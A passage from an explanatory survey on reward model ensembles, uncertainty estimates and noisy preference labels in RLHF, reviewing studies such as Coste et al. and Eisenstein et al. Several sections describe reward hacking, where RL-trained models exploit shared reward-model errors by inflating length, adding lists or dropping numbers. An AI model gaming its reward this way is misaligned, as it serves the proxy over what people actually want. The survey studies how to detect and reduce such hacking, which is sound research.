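| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| C | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | -2.5 |

Averaging selects A, while both cautious rules select B. B is the better choice if A contains an invented quotation that only the fifth model penalises, but A is better if it is a good response that the fifth model has scored too low. One member's large overestimate is enough to put C ahead of B under averaging, a weakness that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) points out.

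The cautious rules need comparable scores from the members. Because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, one member could score every response 10 points lower than the others. A rule that takes the lowest score would then ignore the other four members. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial but often overlooked.

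Label noise can also change which option a variance penalty favors. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a true reward difference of 3 shrinks to about 1.2, or 40% of its size. If all the scores in the table shrank to 40%, their averages would too, but their variances would shrink to 16%. After the penalty, A would score 0.88 and B 0.87, so the rule would now choose A. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance, would still choose B.

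### Early attempts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots, using people's comparisons of short clips. They trained a bagged ensemble of reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which its members disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing the clips this way made the results worse.

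They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. A random answer is wrong half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%. The model's predicted probability becomes 0.05 plus 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry probability, which is forward correction applied to comparisons.

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving applied bagged ensembles to language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was only weakly correlated with its errors. Choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

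### A test with a quarter of the labels wrong

Coste and colleagues ran the most direct test of reward model ensembles under label noise. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, which let them measure the "true" reward of any response. This model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the dataset they flipped 25% of the labels. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, that differed only in random seed.

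They optimised a language model against these ensembles in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning, here with the PPO algorithm, trains the model to write highly rewarded responses more often.

Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the original model would write. KL divergence is the usual measure of how far the responses have moved from the original model's, and for best-of-n it is ln n - (n-1)/n. Coste and colleagues tried at most 12,500 responses, which gives 8.4 nats. PPO has no such limit. Most of the PPO runs stayed below 150 nats, calculated slightly differently, but some went further. PPO therefore has more opportunity to reach responses unlike anything the reward models were trained on.

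For best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final true reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. Taking the lowest score or penalising variance did not lead to overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when labels were noisy, which fits the example of response C.

For PPO, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the original model prevented it without a notable loss of reward. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which reduced the true reward considerably.

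The members disagreed much more at the start with noisy labels than with clean ones. When PPO maximised the average score, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, but with a variance penalty it rose by only about 20%. Without the penalty, the language model was therefore moving towards responses that the members disagreed about. The higher starting variance may come from memorisation, since each member trained for five passes through the data. Members with different seeds can fit the same wrong label but score other responses differently.

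These results suggest that ensembles are more useful when labels are noisy. However, random label flips are easier for an ensemble to handle than human mistakes that consistently favour long or confident answers, because those mistakes would push all the members in the same direction.

### Other noise rates

Newer experiments with noisy preference labels mostly measure reward models' performance but don't test whether disagreement between models still reveals errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with different shares of random labels. With half the labels random, its accuracy was 75.7% on RewardBench and 62.9% on RM-Bench, a harder test with misleading differences in style. With only random labels, accuracy fell to 53.2% and 45.2%. Safety comparisons were the most robust to the noise, probably because their correct answers are clearer.

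*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tests forward correction on flipped labels. On a safety dataset, the correction reduced the average absolute error from 0.273 to 0.113, but the average squared error only from 0.089 to 0.083. This is probably because the correction moves predictions closer to 0 and 1, so that most are nearly right but a few are badly wrong, whereas nearly all the uncorrected predictions are moderately wrong. Squared error is the better measure of the quality of the probabilities because it is a proper loss, and it fell only slightly.

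A high share of flipped labels can be less harmful than it sounds. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the paper's predicted scaling trend still held, with a slightly looser fit. The labels followed Bradley-Terry probabilities, so most of the flips would be between responses of nearly equal reward, where the labels need no correction.

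### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about the shared pretrained model. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

On comparisons like those in the training data, the models were almost equally accurate. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's choices.

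This made ensembles with different pretraining more useful. In best-of-n selection of summaries with a single reward model, the chosen summary beat one from the original model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five models that had the same pretraining, and to 90% with an ensemble that had different pretraining. But pretraining several large models is expensive, so most developers would have to use ensembles with the same pretraining.

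Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the members shared:

- The share of an assistant's answers containing lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the preferred responses in the training data had this format.
- Summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

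Cautious scoring can't do much about this. Suppose all five members have learned to reward length, adding between 0.08 and 0.12 points for every 10 extra words. For 300 extra words, the bonuses range from 2.4 to 3.6. The members disagree more as responses get longer, but even the lowest score rewards the extra length. If the bonuses are evenly spaced and we subtract half the variance from the mean, the score would keep rising until a response had 5,000 extra words.

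Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the ways of combining scores. Averaging was usually at or near the top, while taking the lowest score was worse overall. This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' results under label noise, but differences between the experiments may explain why. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random and used much smaller reward models, which probably made individual errors more important. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their assistant and summary reward models on human judgements. They also found a slight advantage for the cautious rules with their smaller models on summaries.

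An evaluator trained on the same labels as an ensemble can also share its errors, which makes the ensemble look more reliable than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues mainly evaluated their ensembles with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A separate language model that hadn't trained on those comparisons detected more reward hacking.

### Comparing ways to estimate uncertainty

*RewardUQ* tested four methods on the same data:

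- 20 small heads on a frozen language model.
- Eight sets of adapters, each with its own head.
- A single DPO-trained model that makes 20 predictions, each with a different random part of its final layer switched off.
- A single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of how uncertain its parameters are.

Each method gives a response a reward and an interval around it. If the intervals for two responses don't overlap, the prediction of which is better counts as confident. The methods were trained on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. The paper's ranking score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

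The Bayesian head did best in most settings but did worse than the 20 heads on the smallest dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. Those two methods did much better with a model already trained on 26 million comparisons than with a general-purpose one. With the general-purpose model, the adapters and the DPO-trained model did better than the frozen methods because they could adjust the network.

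Part of this advantage may come from accuracy instead of better uncertainty estimates. By the paper's formula, a model that is 90% accurate and has intervals of zero width scores 0.62. A model that is 80% accurate, with 50% of all its predictions confident and correct and 5% confident and wrong, scores only 0.46, even though its uncertainty estimates are useful.

The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to larger models being more overconfident. The evidence for this is mixed, because smaller models were also slightly overconfident in their confident predictions. Expected calibration error was typically below 0.10 for all methods, though one ensemble of heads on a 32-billion-parameter model had unusually unreliable intervals.

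The paper didn't vary label noise or use the reward models for reinforcement learning. Its test responses don't come from a language model trained to exploit these reward models, so the results don't show whether the intervals widen when reward hacking begins.

### Staying close to the original model when rewards are uncertain

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, use the variance between reward models to control how far each response's probability may move during training. In their solution, the new probability is proportional to

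old probability × exp(reward/(β × variance)).

With β = 1, a reward of 2 with a variance of 1 multiplies a response's old probability by 7.4 before rescaling. The same reward with a variance of 4 multiplies it by only 1.6.

They trained the small language model GPT-2 80 times with this method and 80 times with ordinary PPO, using ten reward models on a shared frozen network. Ordinary PPO made the model worse than its starting point in 29% of runs, compared with 5% for the variance-aware method. The average rewards, 0.31 and 0.34, did not differ significantly. In six further tests with rewards from prompted language models, the variance-aware method also had lower risk and no significant change in average reward.

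The lower risk may come partly from a stronger penalty on all changes. Ordinary PPO gives this penalty a weight of 1, while the new method uses the variance as the weight. If a prompted language model gives a response a range of 40 to 60, the variance is 33, so the penalty is 33 times as strong. A fairer comparison would give ordinary PPO a fixed penalty of the same average strength, to test whether knowing which rewards are uncertain helps.

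### Asking a stronger judge

Developers can also use uncertainty to decide which comparisons to send to a stronger judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) send uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering. They estimate uncertainty with a single reward model whose final layer measures how unfamiliar a comparison is, but an ensemble's disagreement could serve the same purpose. They don't select comparisons because the reward model's prediction is nearly even, since that may reflect real differences in taste, which a stronger judge can't resolve.

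The table shows accuracy in percent when the judge received the most uncertain comparisons or the same number of random ones:

| Test | Share sent to the judge | Most uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
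| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

The uncertainty estimate clearly identified comparisons on which the reward model was unreliable, but the benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. On a test of difficult prompts, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without the judge and 29.8% when the judge handled the most uncertain 18% of comparisons. It was 28.5% when the judge handled a similar share chosen at random.

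This kind of uncertainty doesn't reveal wrong labels, because a comparison that resembles thousands of mislabelled ones gets a low uncertainty estimate and never reaches the judge. Random noise can even lower the estimate, since each training comparison reduces the uncertainty around it in proportion to p(1-p), where p is the model's predicted probability. If 20% noise moves p from 0.95 to 0.77, p(1-p) rises from 0.05 to 0.18, so the estimated uncertainty is lower even though the labels are less informative.

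### Using ensemble votes to find wrong labels

An ensemble's votes can also help clean the training data. Wang and colleagues' ten reward models, described in the previous section, contradicted about a quarter of the recorded preferences on average. Developers can flip such labels, remove the comparisons or have people recheck them.

Suppose 20 out of 100 comparisons have the wrong label, and the ensemble's predictions differ from 25 of the labels, of which 16 are wrong and nine are right. Flipping all 25 would correct 16 errors and create nine, leaving 13% of the labels wrong. Removing them would leave four wrong labels among 75, or about 5%. If reliable people checked those 25 labels and corrected the wrong ones, 4% would still be wrong, but no data would be lost.

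Votes are less useful for checking labels if the members have memorised those labels, and Wang and colleagues trained every model on all the labels. In a bagged ensemble of ten, an average of about 3.7 members would not have trained on a given comparison. Counting only those members' votes would avoid the problem, though a check based on fewer votes is less reliable.

Automatic cleaning can also damage calibration, because the ensemble's votes can flag honest minority preferences as errors. If developers flip or remove those labels, every member of a new ensemble trained on the cleaned data will be overconfident in the majority's choice, and disagreement among the members won't reveal the missing preferences.
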